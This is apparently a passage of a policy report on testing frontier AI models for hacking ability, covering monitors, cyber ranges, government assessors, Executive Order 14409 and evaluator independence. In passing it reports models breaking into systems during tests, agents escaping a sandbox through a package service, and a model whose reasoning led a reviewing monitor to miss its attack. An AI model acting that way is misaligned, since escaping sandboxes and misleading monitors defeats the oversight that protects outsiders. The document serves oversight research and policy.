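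Live monitoring is probably the most valuable of these measures, but it can fail too. Anthropic checked whether its current monitors would have caught its first three incidents. Those that watch and block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Another type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor, itself an AI system, concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. A monitor should therefore assess a model's actions on other systems separately from the model's explanation of them. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, that detecting an incident after the fact will not be enough.

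### What offline tests miss

Real attackers' agents can use the internet to look up documentation, download tools, search for leaked passwords and write to a target's employees. A model's failure in an offline test is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, though how much weaker is unclear. An assessor could estimate the difference by running the same range twice, once with a large stored copy of useful web pages and tools and once without.

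A stored copy of the files a model needs is also a workable compromise for routine testing, but only if it is isolated from the outside world. OpenAI's package service was meant to give agents the software they needed without direct access to the internet, but agents escaped through it. Copying the files onto the test machine before the run would be safer than giving agents a live service to attack. But the assessor then has to guess what the model will need, and a capable model could fail because a tool is missing.

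Simulated websites and people can replace some of what the model loses. In UK AISI's test of Astra, they reproduced a whole supply-chain attack without putting a real project at risk. But convincing simulations are expensive to build, and as models get better at recognising them, their behaviour in a simulation reveals less about what they would do elsewhere.

For the few questions that need the real internet, assessors could allow access only to a short list of sites, with a person approving each attempt to send data out. This would be slow, and a model that has to wait for approval may act differently from one working alone. These drawbacks are still acceptable when the model being tested can break into companies. The open internet access AISI allowed in July put open-source volunteers at risk, though they had not agreed to take part.

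Assessors testing capability can partly make up for the loss by leaving a larger safety margin when a model comes close to succeeding offline. This is harder for propensity, because good behaviour in a sealed environment doesn't show how close the model came to misbehaving. Mythos 5 had passed Anthropic's checks before its release, but those checks had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and showed signs of being both simulated and real.

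## Governments as assessors

UK AISI was the only public body among the assessors whose tests affected outsiders in July 2026. It had no legal power over the models it was testing. British and American government testers depend on developers' consent, whereas the EU AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. These differences affect how much a government can learn about a model before its release, and whether the company has to act on the findings.

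### Four bodies and their powers

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. No statute entitles it to see a model, so it negotiates access with each developer. Microsoft is among the companies that have signed an agreement with it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The institute's findings are only advisory. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that the model solved Zero Energy. A developer may strengthen its safeguards after such a result, but AISI cannot require it to.

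CAISI also tests models under agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and the agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers to five. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the government had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

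CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, on a budget of $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. Running an existing cyber range is cheap, but a new one like Zero Energy takes months to build, and a small centre can afford few such projects.

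Besides testing models, CAISI serves as the AI industry's main contact in the US government. According to NIST, CAISI's tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An alarming report on an American model could encourage such regulation. CAISI therefore has an interest in how foreign governments see the companies it assesses, though this does not show that it has softened any result.

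Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA its role in assessing models. Three days after signing it, President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA is therefore a customer of the companies whose models it assesses.

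The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission, to which the office belongs, has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. If these don't show whether a company has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, Article 92 lets it test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce the risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

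The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can check in advance whether a model will exceed this threshold, which they cannot do with the NSA's because it is classified.

The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it must assess four kinds of risk for such models, including cyber offence, which includes enabling less skilled people to carry out sophisticated attacks. They must also have qualified, independent outsiders test the model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or they searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter in cybersecurity, where few organisations can build a realistic cyber range. Companies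 that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Even in the EU, a developer does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. The office can act afterwards, which works reasonably well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers but badly for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it.

| Body | Basis of its role | Access to models | Power over a release |
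|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Government decision | By agreement | Advice only |
| CAISI | Government decision and agreements with five developers | By agreement | Advice only |
| NSA | Executive Order 14409 | By agreement, for up to 30 days | Decides what counts as a covered frontier model but cannot block it under the order |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Can demand it | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

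China has required companies to file generative AI services with its Cyberspace Administration since 2023, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. This requirement is not evidence that the Chinese state tests models for hacking ability.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

An earlier version of the American order would have asked developers for 90 days' access. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign, because he thought it might weaken the American lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the earlier version, said the change would let companies comply without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

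Section 3 gives the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up the system. The Pentagon acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

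Clause (a) requires these departments to develop and maintain a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director determines this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others at the Pentagon. NIST is not on the list, although NIST's CAISI had already carried out dozens of evaluations. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

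Clause (a) doesn't make it entirely clear how much the NSA's director decides. The sentence about his decision comes directly after the one about the threshold, so he may only set the threshold. Clause (b), which describes how a developer finds out whether a model qualifies, refers more loosely to "the Federal Government". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, both take the order to mean that he also decides which models meet the threshold.

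Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

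The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Some press accounts do not clearly distinguish the two releases. For a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, the government's period would end when those organisations received it. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one week would still be within the framework.

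Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so an assessor could complete 46 such runs in sequence, and more in parallel. Thirty days is probably too short to design a new range if a model solves all the existing ones. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that GPT-6 Astra was Critical to concluding that it was, even though it had built the model.

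Access under clause (b) is subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and "use". A developer could therefore ask the government to agree to use an unreleased model only for testing, not in intelligence operations. The order leaves these terms to be set in the framework.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permit system for AI models. The clause limits how officials can interpret the section, but it doesn't stop Congress from creating such a system or remove the government's powers under other laws. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues in SecureWorld that a voluntary review is the most the president could create without Congress, since existing national security laws give no obvious basis for forcing companies to hand over models.

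Ten days later, the government directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. This only partly supports Hogue-Spears's argument, because the directive restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to submit them for testing. Still, a company deciding whether to volunteer has to consider that the government can restrict its model by other means.

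The order gives developers little protection against a mistaken designation. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that a company that declines to take part still cannot refuse the designation, which rests on a test it can neither see nor challenge. Under section 5 of the Federal Register text, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Under section 3, the designation has few consequences for a company that refuses to take part, so an error might do it little harm. The harm could be much greater if customers, insurers or other government departments began to rely on the designation.

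### Implementation up to December 2026

The framework was due by 1 August. On 4 August, Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported a White House official's statement that the government had finished the framework on time and was discussing the next steps. That week the White House told major developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

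Excluding open-weight models is a serious gap, because tests before release matter most for them. The administration values American open models because they cut costs and let organisations use AI without sending sensitive data to another company, and it wants them to compete with Chinese ones. Any delay from a review would be short, because the programme is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days, although it might affect only American developers, since Chinese ones are unlikely to volunteer. CAISI can still test open-weight models separately, as it did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

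On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One points out that "access" could mean several things, including using a model through its developer's servers, installing it on a government network or testing it before release. Kosiba described many conversations with developers but did not name any company or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model. His remarks therefore don't show that companies were taking part or that the programme was fully running. The five developers' agreements with CAISI came before the order, so they don't show who joined the programme either.

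The cost is also uncertain. The order relies on money that Congress has already approved, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for some of the new work. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reported, citing unnamed current and former officials, that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips. If the report is accurate, the sum is 900 times CAISI's annual budget. The request came before the order and was meant to let spy agencies run the latest models for all their work, so the sum is not the cost of the testing programme.

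In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact that includes outside auditors. As of the Associated Press report in November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, said the role of government testers becomes unclear if companies also set up their own evaluation systems and hire outsiders. One role is testing with classified knowledge, which the NSA's programme can use and private auditors lack.

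Some members of Congress want to make the reviews compulsory. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before deploying them or after changing them substantially. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a company would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, so an understaffed agency would let models through without a completed review.

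Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, opposes traditional regulation because he thinks any rules would be obsolete within 48 hours and would strangle the industry. His point about obsolescence is strong against a law that fixes a particular test or score, since models completely solved several benchmarks within months in 2026. It is weaker against the Gottheimer bill, which would fix the duty to provide access and let the NSA decide how to examine the model. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

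### The case for state assessors

Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that developers and private evaluators do not. The NSA may know which tools a hostile state already has and where its operations usually fail, so it could better judge whether a model removes that bottleneck. Knowledge of defenders also matters, as in the NCSC's interpretation of the Zero Energy result.

Governments can also test models on systems that private evaluators may not access. In June an unnamed US official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had used a Mythos model to look for flaws in highly sensitive government systems, and that it had found some within hours. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The official cautioned that finding vulnerabilities within hours did not mean the model could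 exploit them that quickly, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Even the official's more modest account is evidence about real, well-protected systems, which cyber ranges can only imitate.

Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a good argument for government involvement in tests that use classified information, but a much weaker one for tests such as ExploitBench, which anyone with enough skill and computing power can run. Private evaluators could also obtain clearances with government sponsorship.

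A government assessor has a duty to the public and does not sell models. A developer loses revenue when it delays a release, and a private evaluator may lose a client if its findings are unwelcome. UK AISI receives its budget whether or not OpenAI likes its results. But it relies on OpenAI's willingness to keep providing models, so a legal right of access would make its independence more secure.

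Finally, a government can use what it learns to reduce harm. Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches. The order directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A model adds less harm when defenders can use it too, so an assessor that quickly passes on the flaws it finds can do more good than one that only publishes a score.

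### An assessor that also attacks

The NSA's interests do not always match those of defenders. General Joshua Rudd heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which carries out military cyber operations. Cyber Command is building systems that will let its operators switch between AI models from different suppliers, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA is using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model can find weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

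If a model under test finds a zero-day in widely used software, the agency can either tell the manufacturer, whose patch will protect everyone who installs it, or keep the flaw secret for spying. In the US, several agencies already make such decisions through a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. As models find more flaws, the agencies will have to make more of these decisions, and each flaw they keep secret leaves hospitals and companies exposed to anyone else who finds it.

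The agency may also want to use a dangerous model itself. This could lead it to overstate the danger to keep the model from others, or to understate it to keep the developer cooperative. No one has shown that either has happened, and outsiders would struggle to detect it because the benchmark is classified.

Supporters of the NSA's role can reply that people who break into networks for a living are well placed to recognise a model that does it well. No American civilian agency has as much experience. This is a convincing reason to use the NSA's specialists as testers, but a weaker one to let its director set the threshold, since a civilian official could do that with the specialists' evidence. Britain has divided the work in roughly this way. UK AISI, in a civilian ministry, ran the Zero Energy tests, and the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design and advised organisations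 on the results.

Letting the same office set and apply a standard creates another problem, even if everyone involved acts in good faith. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the NSA has both the expertise and the authority to catch its mistakes. Such mistakes are likely, since even careful testers make them, as the router error in Zero Energy showed. Similar faults in a classified benchmark could go unnoticed for much longer.

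Central testing also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that government systems holding sensitive details of models and threats could become targets.

### Too few people and chips

CAISI has lost staff, and its budget is small for the number of models it is supposed to cover. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would establish the centre in law. The House science committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that House legislation Obernolte co-wrote would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and that he hopes to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January. The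 annual funding would be ten times CAISI's current budget and somewhat more than UK AISI's.

Even with more money, governments could not quickly hire more testers, because people who can find zero-days and also understand AI models can earn far more at the companies they would assess. People also move between government and these companies. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the American institute under President Biden, later joined Anthropic. Such moves give testers useful experience, but a testing agency needs rules that bar staff from assessing the models of a recent or future employer.

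The intelligence agencies have much larger budgets but have lacked suitable computers. According to The Next Web, a shortage of chips for classified networks left them unable to fully install or test the latest AI tools. If the NSA had to cut its tests short, it could underestimate what a model can do. The NSA could run a model on the developer's servers instead, but the developer might then see parts of a classified test.

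Access has also been uneven between agencies. In April the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA, which would have to warn hospitals about the model, did not.

### Political control

CAISI had three leaders within a few months in 2026. In April the government pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and a Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also run CAISI until the Commerce Department found a replacement, which it expected to do within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

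Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The government had already told CAISI in June to pause its public reports, which makes the fear more plausible, but no evidence has emerged that anyone changed a test result.

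Closer ties to the White House could also bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, some people told the Associated Press. Attention matters because a finding is of little use if nobody with authority reads it. In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But an assessor can inform the White House without reporting to it. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration in June to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*), so a separate civilian assessor has some support within the president's own party.

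An assessor can also lose access to models because of political disputes. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). Defense One links the loss to the dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls, and reports that the administration later lifted the restrictions. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists had objected to the directive behind the dispute, arguing that it took good tools away from defenders and that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws.

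The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. If the NSA found an Anthropic model exceptionally dangerous, the finding could be correct, but the company would have reason to wonder whether the dispute had influenced it.

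The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and the influence of outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. The problem could recur under any president, because CAISI has no basis in law and any administration can redirect it. A statute could give its director a fixed term and require the centre to report to Congress as well. Congress already has its own assessor, the Government Accountability Office, which covertly tested four companies' safeguards and did not need the White House's approval. But covert tests of public products cannot show what an unreleased model can do without its safeguards.

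### Research centres as a check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres do long-term technical work for the government under special contracts. The federation's candidates are a security centre run by MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and have secure buildings and existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark.

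The Federation compares its plan with FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, in which an independent assessor examines the product and government officials decide whether to authorise it. Under the plan, a research centre would examine the evidence about a model, and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. Because their contracts restrict work for outside clients, the centres would not depend on money from the developers.

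An extra assessor would add expense and delay. The Federation replies that the cost is manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and facilities. This answers the concern about expense better than the one about delay, since the order allows at most 30 days. The centres could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark for broken tasks, leaked answers and scoring rules that reward cheating, all before any model arrives. They could then review only the disputed results during the 30 days.

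Making the centres independent of the NSA is harder. They would not rely on developers but would rely on the Pentagon, which pays them and oversees the agency they are supposed to check. They would probably report a faulty task, but they might be slower to argue that the threshold suits the NSA's interests, because they would be criticising part of the department that renews their contracts. Sending their findings to NIST and the congressional intelligence committees at the same time would make unwelcome results harder to suppress.

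A research centre under the Commerce Department would avoid this dependence. The Federation has separately proposed one in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, but the new centre would first have to recruit staff and build secure facilities. The existing centres are therefore the better choice for the next year or two, and a civilian centre could take over later.

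The Federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for "trusted partners". The order gives no criteria, so a company that writes software for rural hospitals cannot tell whether it qualifies for early access or what it would have to change. Published criteria would also make it easier to notice if the government favoured large or politically connected companies. They would reveal little to attackers, since they would describe the organisations that can use a model rather than the tests the model has to pass.

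## Independent evaluators and what independence requires

An evaluator can be independent of one organisation but not another. The research centres that could check the NSA's work, for example, would be independent of AI developers, but the Pentagon would pay them. The company whose model is being assessed usually has the most to gain from a favourable result. It can influence the evaluator in seven ways, and an outsider can check for each of them.

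### Seven parts of independence

An evaluator paid by a developer may soften a finding to keep the contract. If the developer also picks the evaluator, the developer can get fewer adverse findings without any improper agreement, by choosing an evaluator whose methods tend to find less. Whoever sets the scope also decides which questions get answered. If the contract covers only hacking puzzles, the evaluator can't report on a model's propensity to attack outsiders, however good the puzzles are.

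The more access an evaluator has, the more evidence it can gather, but others see only what it has the right to publish. Staff ties matter because people tend to judge friends, former colleagues and possible future employers less strictly than strangers. Finally, the developer may be able to drop the evaluator. This affects the evaluator even if it never happens, because an organisation that hopes to test the developer's next model knows that a harsh report could prevent it from doing so.

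In the table, "strong" means the developer has little control over that part, "partial" means it shares control or must consent, and "weak" means it largely decides. The access ratings instead describe how much the evaluator can see. The last column is based on the US rules for financial auditors of listed companies, because the annual AI audits under Illinois's SB 315 do not begin until 2028.

| Part | Developer's own team | Government bodies | Irregular | METR | Statutory auditors |
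|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Weak: salaries | Strong: public money | Probably weak: a business that works for developers | Strong: donors pay, though developers supply access and tokens | Weak: the audited company pays |
| Choice of evaluator | Weak | Partial: developers must agree, except in the EU | Weak: the developer chooses | Partial: needs consent for unreleased models | Partial: independent directors choose |
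| Scope | Weak | Strong: they design their own tests | Partial: own methods, agreed subject | Partial: own methods, agreed subject | Strong: public standards |
| Access | Strong | Partial: often without safeguards, but by agreement | Partial: by agreement | Partial: has included internal models | Strong: companies must open their books |
| Publication | Weak | Partial: CAISI had to pause its reports | Partial: publishes some results | Partial: companies approve the release of private facts | Strong: the audit opinion is public |
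| Staff | Weak: employees | Partial: some come from developers or join them | Unclear | Weak: former laboratory staff and social ties | Partial: waiting periods before some job moves |
| Security against being dropped | Weak | Partial: can lose access but keep their budgets | Weak: can lose a client | Partial: can still test public models | Partial: companies must disclose a change of auditor |

METR's ratings are based mostly on its own disclosures. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and it labels each one as a partnership or as having no company involvement. It tested the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without their developer's involvement, for example, so a company that drops METR cannot stop it from examining a released model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026),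 METR saw the participating companies' most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. According to the report, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, as an organisation that had carried out outside tests it had commissioned. OpenAI also said that assessors received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams apply their own methods in such work, which for GPT-5 included tests of offensive cybersecurity. Irregular did report bad news to OpenAI when it disclosed one of the break-ins in its test environment, but OpenAI, as the client, then decided what to tell the public.

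Financial auditors have the strongest legal position, but the companies they audit still pay them. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company. Enron collapsed the following year after years of misleading accounts. American law has since restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

### The case against self-assessment

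The argument that developers should not assess their own models starts from their commercial interest in releasing them. They do have this interest, although a disaster would be expensive for them too.

The argument also depends on assessments leaving room for judgement. If every test gave one number and the law fixed the limit, the tester's interests would hardly matter. Cyber tests leave a lot of room for judgement. In the Dreadnode study, GPT-5.4's score ranged from 9% to 43%, depending on the instructions and how the testers counted cheating. Developers also decide how many tokens to use and when to stop trying.

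A further premise is that people with a stake in the answer tend to resolve such doubts in their own favour, often without noticing. AI developers have a mixed record on this. Anthropic at first gave the more comfortable explanation of its models' break-ins, then ran the experiments that changed its mind. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on incomplete evidence, which was the cautious choice. A commercial interest is still a reason to expect that, over many decisions, more of the errors will favour release, although it doesn't predict each verdict.

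Outsiders must also be unable to correct those errors from what the developer publishes. They are less able to correct errors about safeguards than errors about capability, because only the developer has the logs.

Finally, the argument requires that someone else can assess the models better than their developers can. Otherwise, the flaws in self-assessment are no reason to replace it. Even if someone else can, the argument supports only the conclusion that developers should not have the final say on their own models, not that they should stop testing them.

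### What outsiders lack

Developers can argue that they know the model best, since their staff trained it, can examine every version and can quickly repeat a test. Outside evaluators are few and have ties of their own, and giving them access to a model creates another place from which it could leak.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports part of this reply. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit examined OpenAI's records. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had two days on site at first and six in total. The three had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

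Independent evaluators can be short of researchers even when they are well funded. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months. But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers.

However, developers cause some of the shortcomings they point to. For example, OpenAI decided how long the investigators could spend in its offices. The complaint about outsiders' ties to developers is also a weak defence of self-assessment, because a developer's employees have closer ties to the company than any outsider does. These objections are good reasons not to hand all testing to outsiders, but they are much weaker reasons to reject a plan in which the developer runs most tests and outsiders check its methods, repeat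 the most important results and try attacks of their own.

### Three levels of access

How well outsiders can check a developer depends largely on what they can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level combines a depth of access to the model with an amount of information about it.

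| Level | What the evaluator gets | What a cyber evaluator can find |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning; basic documents | Attacks the model can complete, refusals that hide an ability, and fairly obvious jailbreaks |
| AL2, grey-box | Can also train the model on new examples and see some internal signals; details of internal tests and safeguards | Abilities that ordinary prompts miss, more precise estimates, and gaps in the misuse detectors |
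| AL3, white-box | Can also read and change the model's internal states; full test reports and detailed records of training data | Well-hidden abilities, possible signs of deception, and weaknesses in detectors that the evaluator can examine directly |

Black-box access can include a version of the model without refusal training and with the misuse detectors off, which is all an evaluator needs to run a test like Zero Energy. But with only this access, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested. If a model would write a certain exploit in one attempt out of a thousand, ten attempts will miss the ability 99% of the time.

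Grey-box access lets evaluators briefly train the model further, which can bring out hidden abilities. They can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word or symbol, so they need fewer samples to estimate how often it will give a particular answer. This probably helps more with short answers than with long attacks, because a model can write a working exploit in many ways.

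White-box access also lets evaluators search inside the model for patterns associated with lying or honesty, which could help them investigate whether a model is failing on purpose. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attacks on a model's internal states revealed dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning had missed.

Information from the company can also change how an evaluator interprets a result. For example, an outsider without details of Astra's training data might not have known whether to trust its perfect score on ExploitBench. At a minimum, a company can offer an assurance without supporting details, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results.

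Deep access may achieve little if evaluators have only a few days to use it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed tests.

They suggest AL1 for small updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a model is a step change or a release decision depends on the results. By that standard, Mythos Preview and Astra both needed AL3. But even AL3 mainly covers the model, so an evaluator with AL3 could still not know whether staff respond to alerts, as OpenAI's staff failed to do in June 2026.

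### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

The objection that outsiders are a security risk is hard to assess until someone says what could go wrong. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to do this for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Their matrix sets six types of access, ranging from sending requests to using the developer's computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

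- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks and other ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised login credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

Each combination gets an indicative severity rating. A developer can look up the access an evaluator needs, see which risks are most serious, and choose safeguards for them. Hurel and colleagues divide the safeguards into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

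An evaluator who can only send requests to a model can't alter its weights, but may discover a jailbreak and store it carelessly, so the evaluator and the developer need rules for handling what is found. An evaluator who can also modify the weights could damage the model or plant a weakness in it. The developer might then keep the weights on its own servers, record every change and delete the modified copy afterwards. Neither risk justifies refusing the evaluator access altogether.

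The matrix pressures a developer to explain which risk it fears and why ordinary precautions would not contain it. Its ratings are based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that the list of seven risks is incomplete. The risks also mostly concern harm to the developer and its model, whereas the models that Irregular tested in 2026 harmed outsiders. The matrix rates only the dangers of granting access, so a developer has to weigh these separately against the danger of missing a serious capability.

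### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of an evaluator that companies could bring into their offices. Critics quickly questioned METR's independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR. METR grew out of a team at a research centre that Christiano led, and Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

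METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories, and according to Infobae it also refuses money from their employees. A spokesperson said Christiano had joined the OpenAI board only after the investigation ended.

The reply on funding answers the critics' concern about money well, but they also asked about personal ties. METR has acknowledged, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would generally count as conflicted. The date of Christiano's appointment removes one possible conflict from the finished investigation, but his spouse would still have a conflict in later work on OpenAI.

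Funding can also create indirect conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, and finds shared backers and people who move between its members and the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Readers should be able to learn about a donor's shares in a developer, even if the donor never tries to influence a report.

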